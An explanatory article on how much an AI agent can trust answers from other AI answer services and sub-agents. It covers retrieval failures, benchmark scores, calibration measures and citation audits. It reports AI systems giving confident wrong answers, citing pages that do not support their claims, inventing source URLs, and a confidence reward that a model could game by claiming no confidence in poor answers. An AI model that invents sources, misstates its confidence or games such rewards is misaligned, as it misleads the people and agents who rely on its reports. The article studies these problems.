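# How far AI agents should trust answers generated by other AI services

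## What does an agent get when it asks another AI instead of a source?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pursues a goal by repeatedly calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next step. The model learned many facts in training, but its knowledge has gaps and stops at a certain date, so agents look things up. They can query a database or fetch a web page, but increasingly they ask another AI, which reads the documents and sends back a few sentences of its own.

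The *calling agent* is the AI agent that asks another system a question and acts on the reply. An *answer service* responds to calls from programs with text from a language model. A *sub-agent* is an AI agent that takes on part of another agent's task and reports back. The *primary source* is the document, record or dataset that first establishes a fact.

Suppose a manufacturer lets an agent order pump housings. Company rules allow an order only if the supplier holds a valid quality certificate, so the agent needs the certification date. The primary source is the supplier's entry in the certification body's register, which shows that the certificate was issued on 12 May 2024, is valid for three years and covers only the supplier's northern plant. Two other web pages mention the supplier's certification: a June 2024 press release from the supplier, which gives no date of issue, and a trade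 directory, which still lists an older certificate from 2021.

### The path of one request

The calling agent can leave out relevant details when it puts its need into words. It has the whole order, including the plant that will ship the housings, but may ask only, "When was this supplier certified?" The answer service has no other information about the purchase.

Google's documentation for *Grounding with Google Search*, a feature that connects its Gemini models to the web, describes the process in five steps. A program sends the question with the search tool switched on. The model judges whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it writes one or more search queries and runs them. It then processes the results and writes a reply, which the service returns with links attached to specific passages. Because the model decides whether to search, it can answer without searching. OpenAI's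 web search works the same way in its current developer interface, while the older interface always searches before replying.

The general method is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the traditional version, which fetches the chunks of text most similar to the question. Anthropic's own research system instead searches in several rounds, using what it finds in each round to guide the next. In both designs, the system selects material before the model writes the answer. OpenAI lets developers choose how much material from the search results reaches the model, so two answers that look alike can be based on quite different amounts of source material.

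In the purchasing case, suppose the register sits behind a search form that the service does not fill in. The model retrieves only the press release and the directory. It uses the press release because it is newer, and writes that the supplier received its certification in June 2024, with a link to that page. The calling agent adds three years to that date, finds the certificate valid on the delivery date and places the order. A *handoff* occurs each time one agent passes text or data to another. There is another handoff if the agent files the June date in the company's purchasing records, where other agents will find it.

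The June date is a *hallucination*, meaning a statement that the model's evidence does not support. The press release appeared in June, but it gives no date of issue. If the supplier had announced the news in May, the same inference would have produced the correct date, "May 2024", but that would also have been a hallucination. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's AI laboratories, uses the word for "false, erroneous or misleading statements", which might not include a correct guess. A calling agent has reason to care about correct guesses, because the same kind of inference will produce a wrong date for some other supplier.

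### What stays behind

The sample reply in Google's documentation answers who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. It contains two sentences, the search query that the model used, a block of search suggestions for display, and two links, one to Al Jazeera and one to UEFA. Character positions tie each link to one of the sentences, but the reply doesn't include the passages that the model read on those sites. A program that receives the reply therefore has to open each page to check *citation support*, which is whether the cited page states or implies the claim attached to it.

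An agent that asks another AI also loses the text around a fact. Anyone who opened the register to find the date would see the line that limits the certificate to the northern plant, even if they hadn't thought to ask about plants. An answer service reading the same entry could correctly reply "12 May 2024" and leave that line out, since the question was about a date. If the housings come from the southern plant, an agent relying on that reply would break the company's rule even though the answer was true and the citation accurate.

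An agent also cannot easily see which evidence the other model read and set aside. OpenAI's links in the text show only the most relevant references. Developers must request the full list of addresses that the model consulted, which is often longer. In the purchasing case, the full list would show that the service had looked at the trade directory, but not that the directory gave a different year or why the model preferred the press release. Marchal and colleagues note that the way current models weigh and summarise conflicting sources remains largely opaque, and they expect the problem to grow when several agents work together.

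Knowing which searches the service ran matters most when the answer is negative. "No certificate found" means little if the service tried one query with the company's name misspelt, and more if it tried ten queries in two languages. OpenAI's record of a search usually includes the queries, but not always. A developer who uses Google's or OpenAI's search tool names the model in the request. Other services choose the model themselves, so the calling agent may not know which model wrote the text or whether that model has changed recently.

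An agent that asks another AI rarely learns how uncertain the answer is. The reply formats that Google and OpenAI describe have no field for how likely the answer is to be true. Some services attach a number that an agent could mistake for this likelihood. Tavily, a search company that sells to developers of AI agents, gives each result a score, 0.81 in its example, but the score measures how relevant the page is to the query. A page about a supplier's certification could therefore score highly even if it gives the wrong date.

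Most of these missing items are part of a claim's *provenance*, the record of where it came from and what was done to it along the way. In a proposal for future standards, Marchal and colleagues suggest that one agent's reply to another might include the requested data, the replying agent's digital signature, and a short account of its process that names the sources and explains how it weighted them. In the purchasing case, such a reply would have listed the press release as the only basis for the date and the directory as a conflicting source, giving the calling agent a reason to look further.

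*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) breaks down what a user takes on trust when an agent reports a result. In its example, an agent reports three emails from Alice about a deadline. The user trusts that the agent called the email system, that the system returned three messages, and that "about the deadline" describes them correctly. Any of these can fail on its own. When a calling agent relies on an answer service, the buyer has to trust that the service searched, found the right page and described it correctly, and also that the calling agent described the service's reply correctly.

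### Pages, answers and reports

How much of a source's information reaches an agent depends on the kind of system it asks. Using a search service that returns pages is closest to reading the source directly. Tavily's returns up to five results by default, each with a title, an address and a short piece of content, and it can add the full text of each page on request. The calling agent does the reading, so it can notice details that another AI's answer might omit. By default, though, the short content is an automatic summary of the page. Some other settings instead return snippets taken directly from the page, each at most 500 characters long. Developers can also switch on an option that adds an answer written by a language model, which makes the search service an answer service too.

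An answer service reads the sources for the agent and gives it an answer it can use directly. Exa, which sells both answers and search results, recommends its answer product to developers who want a cited answer and don't need to inspect or rank the raw results, and its search product to those who need the result list. *Answer API for Cited Answers from a Single Query* (2026), from the search company You.com, describes a service that runs one search, checks the citations against the source text and returns a single written answer for $5 per 1,000 calls, or half a cent each. Because the citations are checked inside the service, the calling agent has to trust the service's checking as well as its writing.

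With a sub-agent, both sides usually belong to the same system. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers who build agents on its Claude models, the parent agent passes the sub-agent only a written instruction, unless the sub-agent starts as a copy of the whole conversation. The sub-agent may then open dozens of files, but the parent receives only its final message, not its searches or their results. The parent may summarise that message again before a person sees it. The software scans the message for text that imitates system commands or the start of a new speaker's turn, but it leaves the rest unchanged, so it doesn't correct a wrong date.

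Summaries leave out detail deliberately, because a language model can take in only so much text at once. Anthropic's engineers write that "the essence of search is compression" and describe sub-agents as filters that pass on the most important material. What a sub-agent passes on depends on its instructions, and short instructions caused trouble in early versions of the company's research system. When told to "research the semiconductor shortage", for example, one sub-agent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers also compare repeated summarising to the children's game of telephone, in which a whispered message changes as it is passed along. For some kinds of output, they have sub-agents save their work to files and pass back a reference, so that the lead agent can open the original.

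A sub-agent's work is easier to check afterward than an outside answer service's. Anthropic's software stores each sub-agent's transcript in a separate file, and a developer can resume most sub-agents and ask a follow-up question. A buyer who doubts the June date could trace it to the press release this way. However, the parent agent does not have the transcript in its context when it decides.

Asking more than one system may not give an agent independent confirmation. If the purchasing agent asked two answer services and a sub-agent, and all three found the press release, it would receive three matching replies based on one page. This is called *source dependence*, in which apparently separate sources take a claim from the same origin. The agent can spot this in page results, where the copied wording is visible, but written answers tend to hide it because each model rephrases the claim.

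### Calibrated belief and appropriate reliance

Beliefs are *calibrated* when the confidence behind them matches how often they turn out to be true. For example, nine in ten claims held at 90% confidence should be true. Calibration is a property of many claims, not of a single one, and it can hold without being very useful. A service that is right seven times in ten and attaches 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help anyone tell which answers are wrong.

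*Trust calibration* means matching reliance on a source to how reliable that source is for the question at hand. The question matters because a good record on football results is weak evidence that a source is reliable about certificate dates. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) points out that an agent might be well calibrated on factual accuracy and still overconfident about the quality of its citations or about reasoning over time. The TrustBench system therefore learns separate calibration curves for these dimensions, for each agent and field of use.

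*Appropriate reliance* concerns what the agent then does, which depends on more than what it believes. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) calls this calibrated reliance and defines it as choosing the action, such as delegating, verifying or taking over the task, that has the lowest expected total cost. Suppose the purchasing agent is 90% sure that the certificate covers its order. That may be enough for a few sample housings that it can send back. If the housings will go into hospital equipment, the agent may need to check the register, because a one-in-ten risk of an expensive recall outweighs the small effort of checking. Checking is less worthwhile if the agent must wait a day for the certification body to answer a letter. It is pointless if no result could change the decision, for instance because the supplier has already lost the order on price.

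An agent can do harm by trusting another AI too much or too little. Chu and Huang observe that accepting unreliable work spreads mistakes, while checking everything takes so much work that it defeats the purpose of delegating. Research on automation has long treated both excessive reliance and disuse as hazards. An agent choosing a supplier may buy from an uncertified plant if it trusts too much. If it trusts too little, it may delay the order by rereading every page, or dismiss a correct reply and turn away a qualified supplier because its training data mention only the 2021 certificate. Wrongly rejecting a supplier is harder to notice because there is no purchase to inspect. An agent that distrusts the other system and always takes over the task also never learns how well that system would have done.

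*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures excessive trust by planting false values in what a tool returns, and finds that agents often repeat them. The *adoption rate* is how often an agent repeats a planted false value in its final answer after a tool has returned it. The *override rate* is the adoption rate on questions the model answers correctly without the tool. The override rate is better evidence of excessive trust, because an agent that does not know a certification date has good reason to accept the one it receives. An agent that ignored every tool would score zero on both measures and be useless for purchasing, so when Yang and colleagues test remedies, they also measure how accurate the agents remain when the tool is right.

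## How accurate are AI answer services, and does their confidence show when they are wrong?

To match its trust to a service's reliability, an agent needs to know roughly how often the service is right. Published results for systems that search before writing an answer (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) range from about 2% wrong answers to scores below half of the available points. Much of that gap exists because a RAG answer can fail in several ways, and tests differ in which failures they count.

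### Where a RAG answer goes wrong

In the purchasing case, the answer service gave a wrong date because it never fetched the register, but it could have fetched the register and still been wrong. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates three stages at which a system can fail. In a *retrieval failure*, the system fetches nothing from the right document. In a *packing failure*, the passage with the answer is missing from the text finally selected for the model to read. In a *generation failure*, the model has the passage and still answers wrongly, perhaps by giving the certificate's expiry date.

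Fetching more text makes a retrieval failure less likely but can make a generation failure more likely. In the same study, the model received the right passage more often as the system fetched more chunks. But the answers were best at a moderate number of chunks and got worse beyond it, possibly because the model had to find the relevant lines among more irrelevant ones.

Two studies that sorted errors by cause suggest that better search alone would fix only a minority of them. *FAIR-RAG* (2025), which describes a research system that searches in several rounds, attributes 32.5% of the system's errors to retrieval, 36.5% to the system's own decision-making steps, and 31.0% to generation, where the model had the correct evidence but still answered wrongly. In some generation errors, the model picked the wrong name from a list of candidates or got a comparison wrong, such as who was younger.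 In others, it gave a year, "1922", when the question asked for a decade.

*Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) examines a sample of 100 answers about software. Retrieval misses made up 19%, incomplete answers 24% and overclaiming only 4%. The largest group got small details wrong, such as commands, field names and version numbers. In one case, the documentation blamed an error on an incompatible Windows machine, but the model gave more general causes, such as a wrong name for the container image (the packaged software to be run). Certification dates and plant names are similar small details.

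These shares depend on the threshold a study uses to assign errors to a cause. *RAGExplorer* (2026) presents a tool for diagnosing RAG systems. The tool runs its checks in a fixed order and assigns each error a single main cause. It attributes an error to retrieval when fewer than 70% of the sentences that support the answer rank highly enough. The threshold is 70% because systems can often answer correctly from partial evidence. A stricter threshold would attribute more errors to retrieval and fewer to the model.

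In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. They call a context *sufficient* if it supports some plausible, definite answer. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages are insufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a program can apply the label without knowing the truth. The trade directory alone would be sufficient for "When was this supplier certified?" because it gives the year 2021, even though that certificate is out of date. The June press release would be insufficient because it gives no date of issue.

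Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro for the labelling, after it matched human labels in 93% of 115 test cases. They then tested that model, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 27B, all from 2024, on three sets of questions. In Musique, a set whose questions each combine two to four simpler ones, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient passages. Even with sufficient passages, models that failed usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. With insufficient passages, the leading models were still right 35–62% of the time, sometimes because they knew the fact from training, guessed a yes-or-no question correctly or filled a small gap. A service that declined whenever its passages were insufficient would therefore withhold many correct answers.

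Retrieval also made these models less likely to decline to answer. Without passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of them. With passages, those figures fell to 18.6% and 52%. GPT-4o's rate changed little, from 34.4% to 31.2%.

Newer products still answer from retrieved material that does not settle the question. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) counts 64 wrong answers from CustomGPT.ai and 70 from Gemini on ordinary questions, out of 3,000 answers each, or about 2%. The systems had retrieved material for 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers and all of Gemini's. The study also asked about gaps in the systems' knowledge, where the right response is to decline. Between 0% and 98% of replies drew on the model's training instead, depending on the system's policy for such cases.

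Errors caused by conflicting and outdated sources are harder to count. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) includes a label for answers that put events in the wrong order or confuse past and present, but a grader needs a correct reference answer to apply it. If the reference comes from the same outdated document that the system read, an outdated answer is marked correct. Conversely, Joren and colleagues found cases where the retrieved source contradicted the benchmark's answer, so a model that followed its source was marked wrong.

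### Scores on research, search and news questions

*DRACO* (2026), from the AI search company Perplexity, tests *deep research* systems, which search in many rounds and write a report with citations. Its 100 tasks in ten fields began as requests from Perplexity's users. A language model rewrote them to remove personal details, add context and widen their scope. Experts wrote a checklist for each task, with an average of 39 criteria, and used a language model to help draft it. About half of the criteria concern facts that the report must state correctly, and the rest cover depth of analysis, presentation and citation of primary sources.

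Another language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or unmet. Every criterion has a weight, which is negative for faults such as a false claim. The score is the sum of the weights of the met criteria divided by the sum of the positive weights, limited to between 0% and 100%. Suppose a report earns 150 of 200 available points but makes a false claim with a weight of −25. Its score is (150 − 25) / 200, or 62.5%. In medicine, a dangerous recommendation can carry a weight of −500, which would reduce the same report's score to 0%.

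Perplexity's researchers scored the same systems with three different judges, using Gemini 3 Pro for their main results:

| System | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.6) | 70.5% | 75.5% | 50.4% |
| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.5) | 67.2% | 70.3% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools | 59.8% | 70.1% | 42.7% |
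| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0% | 61.4% | 37.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 52.1% | 49.4% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search and code tools | 46.7% | 58.7% | 31.9% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 41.9% | 41.7% | 25.3% |

Every system scored highest on presentation. Perplexity's best version scored 90.3% there, but 67.9% on factual accuracy and 64.6% on citations. A calling agent therefore shouldn't take clear, well-organised writing as a sign that the facts are right.

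Results also varied by field. In law, Perplexity's best version scored 90.2%, Gemini Deep Research 83.5% and OpenAI's o3 system 66.7%. In medicine, the same systems scored 80.5%, 58.8% and 65.0%, which put Gemini behind OpenAI. Perplexity's switch from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raised its finance score from 56.3% to 71.0%, but its score for finding hard-to-locate facts fell from 68.4% to 58.1%. Each field covers only a small part of the 100 tasks, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

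Later models have scored higher on DRACO, though with different judges. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a leaderboard of published results, listed Claude Mythos 5 first in June 2026 with 86.4%. Anthropic ran that test with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge.

Scores are higher still for questions with short answers that a grader can check. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that a team of ten agents running a pre-release version of Claude Opus 5 scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find facts on the open web. Its best single agent scored about three points less. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic's models of that name scored 94.2% on DeepSearchQA, which has 900 questions that require long searches to compile complete lists.

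Older and open-source research systems did much worse. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) grades only the claims in a report. OpenAI's system scored highest, with an average F1 of 0.55 on 100 queries about science and world events. F1 combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system reported. *DREAM* (2026) scores the factuality of open-source systems out of 100 on doctoral-level questions in English. Tongyi Deep Research scored 55.09, and LangChain's Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, scored 44.64.

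*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the largest audit of news answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from the mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy problems, including outdated information, in 20%.

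### Why the figures differ so widely

The tests count different things as failures. The 2% in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* includes only wrong answers, whereas a DRACO score also falls when facts are missing. On average, a DRACO task has 20.1 factual criteria that reward a correct statement and only 0.4 that penalise a false one. A report containing only true sentences could therefore score 60% because it left out required facts. The news audit's 45% includes answers whose only significant problem is sourcing.

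A single score can also fail to show how often a system declines to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a net score of 0.57 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge without web search. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, and declining counts as zero. A model could reach 0.57 by answering 57% of the questions correctly and declining the rest. Another could reach it by answering every question and getting 21.5% wrong. The first model would be much better for a calling agent that acts on every answer it receives.

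DRACO's tasks are harder than an average request. Perplexity's researchers started from requests where users had shown dissatisfaction or given an earlier reply a thumbs-down. The experts had to revise a task's draft checklist if Perplexity's own system scored above 90% on it, which happened for about 45% of tasks. A system that scores low on DRACO may still do better on a simple question about a certification date.

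The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of system. Steel.dev lists two DRACO scores for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic got 80.4% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and OpenRouter got 58.8% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Perplexity's researchers reported that the order of systems stayed the same across judges, but in their scores OpenAI's o3 system beat Claude Opus 4.5 by about five points when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge and lost by about nine when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. The Claude judge gave both plain Claude models at least ten points more than the Gemini judge did.

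Small details of grading also affect scores. In earlier tests, Anthropic told its models to put their final report between two markers. At high effort, the models sometimes left the markers out, so complete reports scored as if they were empty. The company now has its models save the report to a file and grades only that file.

Automatic judges agree with people fairly often. *CompareDR* (2026) compares pairs of research reports, and its automatic grader agreed with 69 of 80 human preferences. But agreement about which report is better is weaker evidence than agreement about whether a particular statement is true.

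*DRBench Pro* (2026) cautions that comparisons between benchmarks must account for differences in experimental set-up, model version and how the score is defined. In its results, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research covers more of the required material than Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. DRACO puts Perplexity well ahead of o3, but it tested the version on Perplexity's website, which ran on Claude models. Perplexity also built DRACO, and companies ran many of the later tests on their own models.

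Few of these figures come with a human baseline. Experts wrote DRACO's checklists, but the benchmark has no score for experts doing the tasks, so we don't know whether 70.5% is better or worse than a professional's report would score. BrowseComp does have a human baseline. When OpenAI introduced it in 2025, the human testers gave up on about 71% of the questions after two hours of searching. AI agents now do far better than those testers on the questions, which were deliberately written to make the answers hard to find.

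### Measuring stated confidence

An average error rate would matter less if a service gave low confidence to the answers that were likely to be wrong. The usual measure of how well confidence matches accuracy is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To calculate it, a tester sorts answers into groups, or bins, with similar stated confidence. For each bin, the tester takes the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers, ignoring whether the difference is positive or negative. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

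ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a service answers 20 questions about certificates. It gives ten answers with 90% confidence, and seven are right. It gives the other ten with 60% confidence, and five are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 for the first group and 0.1 for the second. Each group holds half of the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. On average, the service's confidence is 15 percentage points away from its accuracy.

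A low ECE does not guarantee that confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers also use *AUROC*, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. The example has 12 correct and 8 wrong answers, which make 96 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 35 pairs, and 46 are ties, so the AUROC is (35 + 23) / 96, or about 0.60. An agent that trusted only the 90% answers would avoid some errors, but three in ten of the dates it accepted would still be wrong.

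### How search affects confidence

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using tools makes a model's confidence more or less reliable. It distinguishes *evidence tools*, such as web search, which bring in outside information of uncertain quality, from *verification tools*, such as a program that runs code and returns a definite result. The first experiment used one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three set-ups: answering from memory, using a tool because its instructions told it to, and using a tool after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts.

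For search, they used Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and HotpotQA, where many answers require combining facts. For code, they used mathematics problems from the AIME contests and the MATH-500 set. They measured the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups. The table gives this confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, with the model's accuracy on the whole test in brackets.

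| Questions | Tool | From memory | Told to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 (15.5%) | 0.901 (34.3%) | 0.948 (43.1%) |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 (18.7%) | 0.911 (22.4%) | 0.967 (27.4%) |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 (12.2%) | 0.915 (4.4%) | 0.868 (18.2%) |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.904 (5.8%) | 0.879 (19.8%) |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 (63.4%) | 0.913 (48.6%) | 0.890 (77.0%) |

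Search made the model right more often, but also more confident when it was wrong. On Natural Questions, accuracy almost tripled between the first and last set-ups, while confidence on wrong answers rose from 0.879 to 0.948. When the model used code, its confidence on wrong answers fell on all three tests. Both the rise with search and the fall with code were statistically significant when answering from memory was compared with using a tool after training.

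Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback each tool gives. Code that contains a mistake often stops with an error message. A search nearly always returns some text, and the model may take text that shares words with the question as support for its answer. This explanation fits the findings about retrieval and declining to answer, but the experiment did not test it directly.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. It paired the search tool only with factual questions and the code tool only with mathematics, so the type of question may account for part of the contrast. Code reduced overconfidence but did not remove it, and the trained model's average confidence on its wrong answers was still at least 0.868. The trained search agent's accuracy is identical to that in the paper's later experiments, where the tool searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia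 rather than the live web.

As a remedy, Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence, *q*, which ranges from 0 to 1. An existing method gives a correct answer a reward of 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong answer −*q*². The reward is highest when the model is right and confident, and lowest when it is wrong and confident. But at zero confidence, correct and wrong answers both get a reward of 0, so a model can avoid penalties by giving poor answers and claiming no confidence in them.

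The new reward always pays more for a correct answer:

- correct answer: 1 + β₁ × [1 − (1 − *q*)²]
- wrong answer: −β₂ × *q*²

The positive numbers β₁ and β₂ set how strongly confidence affects the reward. A correct answer receives a reward of at least 1, and a wrong one receives at most 0. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, a model with a 70% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating 70% confidence. If they differ, it does so by overstating or understating that chance.

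A low ECE can mislead because a model can achieve it while becoming less accurate. Xuan and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter model on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions not used in training. Ordinary search training gave an ECE of 0.610 and an accuracy of 34.8%. The older confidence reward cut the ECE to 0.027, but accuracy fell to 21.2%. The new reward lowered the ECE to 0.192 and raised accuracy slightly, to 36.6%. AUROC also rose from 0.702 to 0.763, meaning the model got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Scaling down the original model's confidence reduced the ECE only to 0.583.

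On the same questions, the ECE also fell for two other models, from 0.441 to 0.150 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.287 to 0.106 for Qwen3-4B, with almost no change in accuracy. The benefit carried over to a commercial web search service, and similar training improved calibration in mathematics with code. But on Natural Questions, all three models still had an ECE between 0.238 and 0.303 after training.

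The largest model in these experiments had 7 billion parameters, and the questions had short, definite answers. Xuan and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for larger models and long reports. They note that earlier benchmarks also found search agents to be worse calibrated with tools than without. A calling agent therefore has some reason to discount the confidence of any search-based service, but no measurement of how large the discount should be for the leading models of late 2026.

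### When a service gives no confidence

When a service gives no confidence estimate with its reply, as with Google's and OpenAI's search tools, a calling agent has to start from how accurate the service has been on similar questions. In the purchasing case, the most useful record would be a few dozen certification dates from the service, checked against the register.

Links do not help much in telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources. Even if every correct answer did too, correct answers would be only 1.02 times (1 / 0.98) as likely as wrong ones to have a citation. Seeing a citation would then raise a 90% chance that the answer is right to at most 90.2%. The link is useful only if the agent opens it, and the page may not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research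 Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten models and research agents and found that 3–13% of the addresses they cited had probably never existed.

The agent could ask the service to state its confidence, but it would have to compare those numbers with outcomes before relying on them. In Xuan and colleagues' first experiment, the trained search agent's average confidence in its wrong answers was about 95%. If a service gives 95% to nearly every answer, the number adds nothing to what the agent could learn from the service's overall accuracy. Other agents may also repeat the number once the answer is saved in a shared file.

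A refusal can be more informative than an answer. CustomGPT.ai declined 289 ordinary questions in the same study, and in 258 of those cases its search had returned no sources. A refusal from such a service is therefore weak evidence that a certificate does not exist. How much an answer means depends on whether the service ever declines, which the agent can test by asking about a supplier that its owner has invented. If the service replies with a certification date, it will probably also make up details about real suppliers when it lacks information.

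An agent can better judge an answer if the service also returns the passages it used. Joren and colleagues combined a model's own confidence with a second model's judgement of whether the passages were sufficient to decide when the first model should decline to answer. Among the questions that were answered, the share answered correctly rose by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, although in one test with Gemma the second model's judgement brought no improvement. Given the text of the June press release, the purchasing agent could check whether it was sufficient to support the answer before placing the order.

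## Do the cited sources support the answer?

Most answer services send links to their sources without the relevant passages. To judge an answer, an agent therefore needs to know how often the linked pages support the service's answers. Figures in published audits range from under 40% to over 90%, partly because auditors use the same words for different measurements.

### Citation precision and citation recall

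*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures that later audits often adapt. *Citation recall* is the share of an answer's statements about the world that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Adding many irrelevant links to well-supported statements would leave recall high but make precision very low. If an answer contained ten statements and fully supported one with a single citation, leaving the other nine uncited, it would have perfect precision but a recall of 10%.

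Some citations support only part of a statement. These count towards precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and no single one does so alone. Suppose an answer service sends the purchasing agent these four statements:

| Statement | Cited pages | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The current certificate dates from 12 May 2024, and the supplier announced it in June. | Register, press release | Each page supports half, and together they support all of it |
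| It covers all of the supplier's plants. | Register | None, because the register limits it to the northern plant |
| An earlier certificate dates from 2021. | Directory, press release | Full support from the directory, none from the press release |
| The current certificate is valid for three years. | None | None |

Two of the four statements have full support, so citation recall is 2/4, or 50%. Three of the five citations count (both in the first row and the directory in the third), so citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. The last statement is true, and the register would confirm it, but it has no link, so it lowers recall without affecting precision.

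Liu and colleagues had people grade answers from four services in early 2023: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). The services whose answers seemed most helpful tended to have the lowest precision, possibly because copying a page closely makes a citation accurate but an answer less useful. This pattern is weak evidence because it comes from only four services.

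### Four tests of a cited claim

An auditor can ask whether the link opens, whether the page is on topic, whether the page supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. The auditor can't check for support unless the page opens, but the claim can be true or false regardless of the other three answers. For example, a service that guesses "May 2024" and cites the press release makes a true claim that its source doesn't support. If the service says that the supplier's current certificate dates from 2021 and cites the trade directory, the directory supports the claim, but the claim is false.

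AI answers are often correct but not fully supported by their cited sources. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a Gemini model writes above Google's search results. It used SimpleQA, a set of over 4,000 difficult factual questions. In early 2026, about 91% of the overviews gave the correct answer, but only 39% were correct and had every claim supported by the cited text. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, even though accuracy improved.

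Oumi checked only whether the answer to the question was true, so the unsupported claim may often have been a side detail. Google said the study had "serious holes", and a spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not represent what people search for.

A tool that detects whether sources support an answer can still be useless for detecting whether the answer is true. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, applied such a tool to 843 biomedical questions, each labeled with a study's yes-or-no conclusion. The tool's agreement with the labels was 0.02, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

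### Links that lead nowhere

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. Pasting any of the excerpts into Google brought up the original article in the first three results. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reported that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. In response to 200 prompts, Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages.

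The test provides little evidence about whether a page supports an answer, because the tools had to identify a text rather than answer a question from it. But some tools cited copies on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the original article, which is another weakness of their links. A copy can support a claim as well as the original, but it isn't the primary source.

Rao and colleagues, who estimated that 3–13% of addresses were invented, distinguished invented links from dead ones by requesting each address and looking up the failures in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They called a link *stale* if the archive held a copy from any date, and invented if it held none. They would count a real but dead page as invented if the archive had never saved it, so their estimate depends on how complete the archive is.

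Deep research agents invented 10.7% of the addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models that ran a simple search. Of the two agents tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research invented 13.3% and OpenAI Deep Research only 3.5%. Most of OpenAI Deep Research's dead links had once worked. For four of OpenAI's search models, including GPT-4.1, the archive had no copy of any dead link, which suggests that those models composed some addresses instead of copying them from search results.

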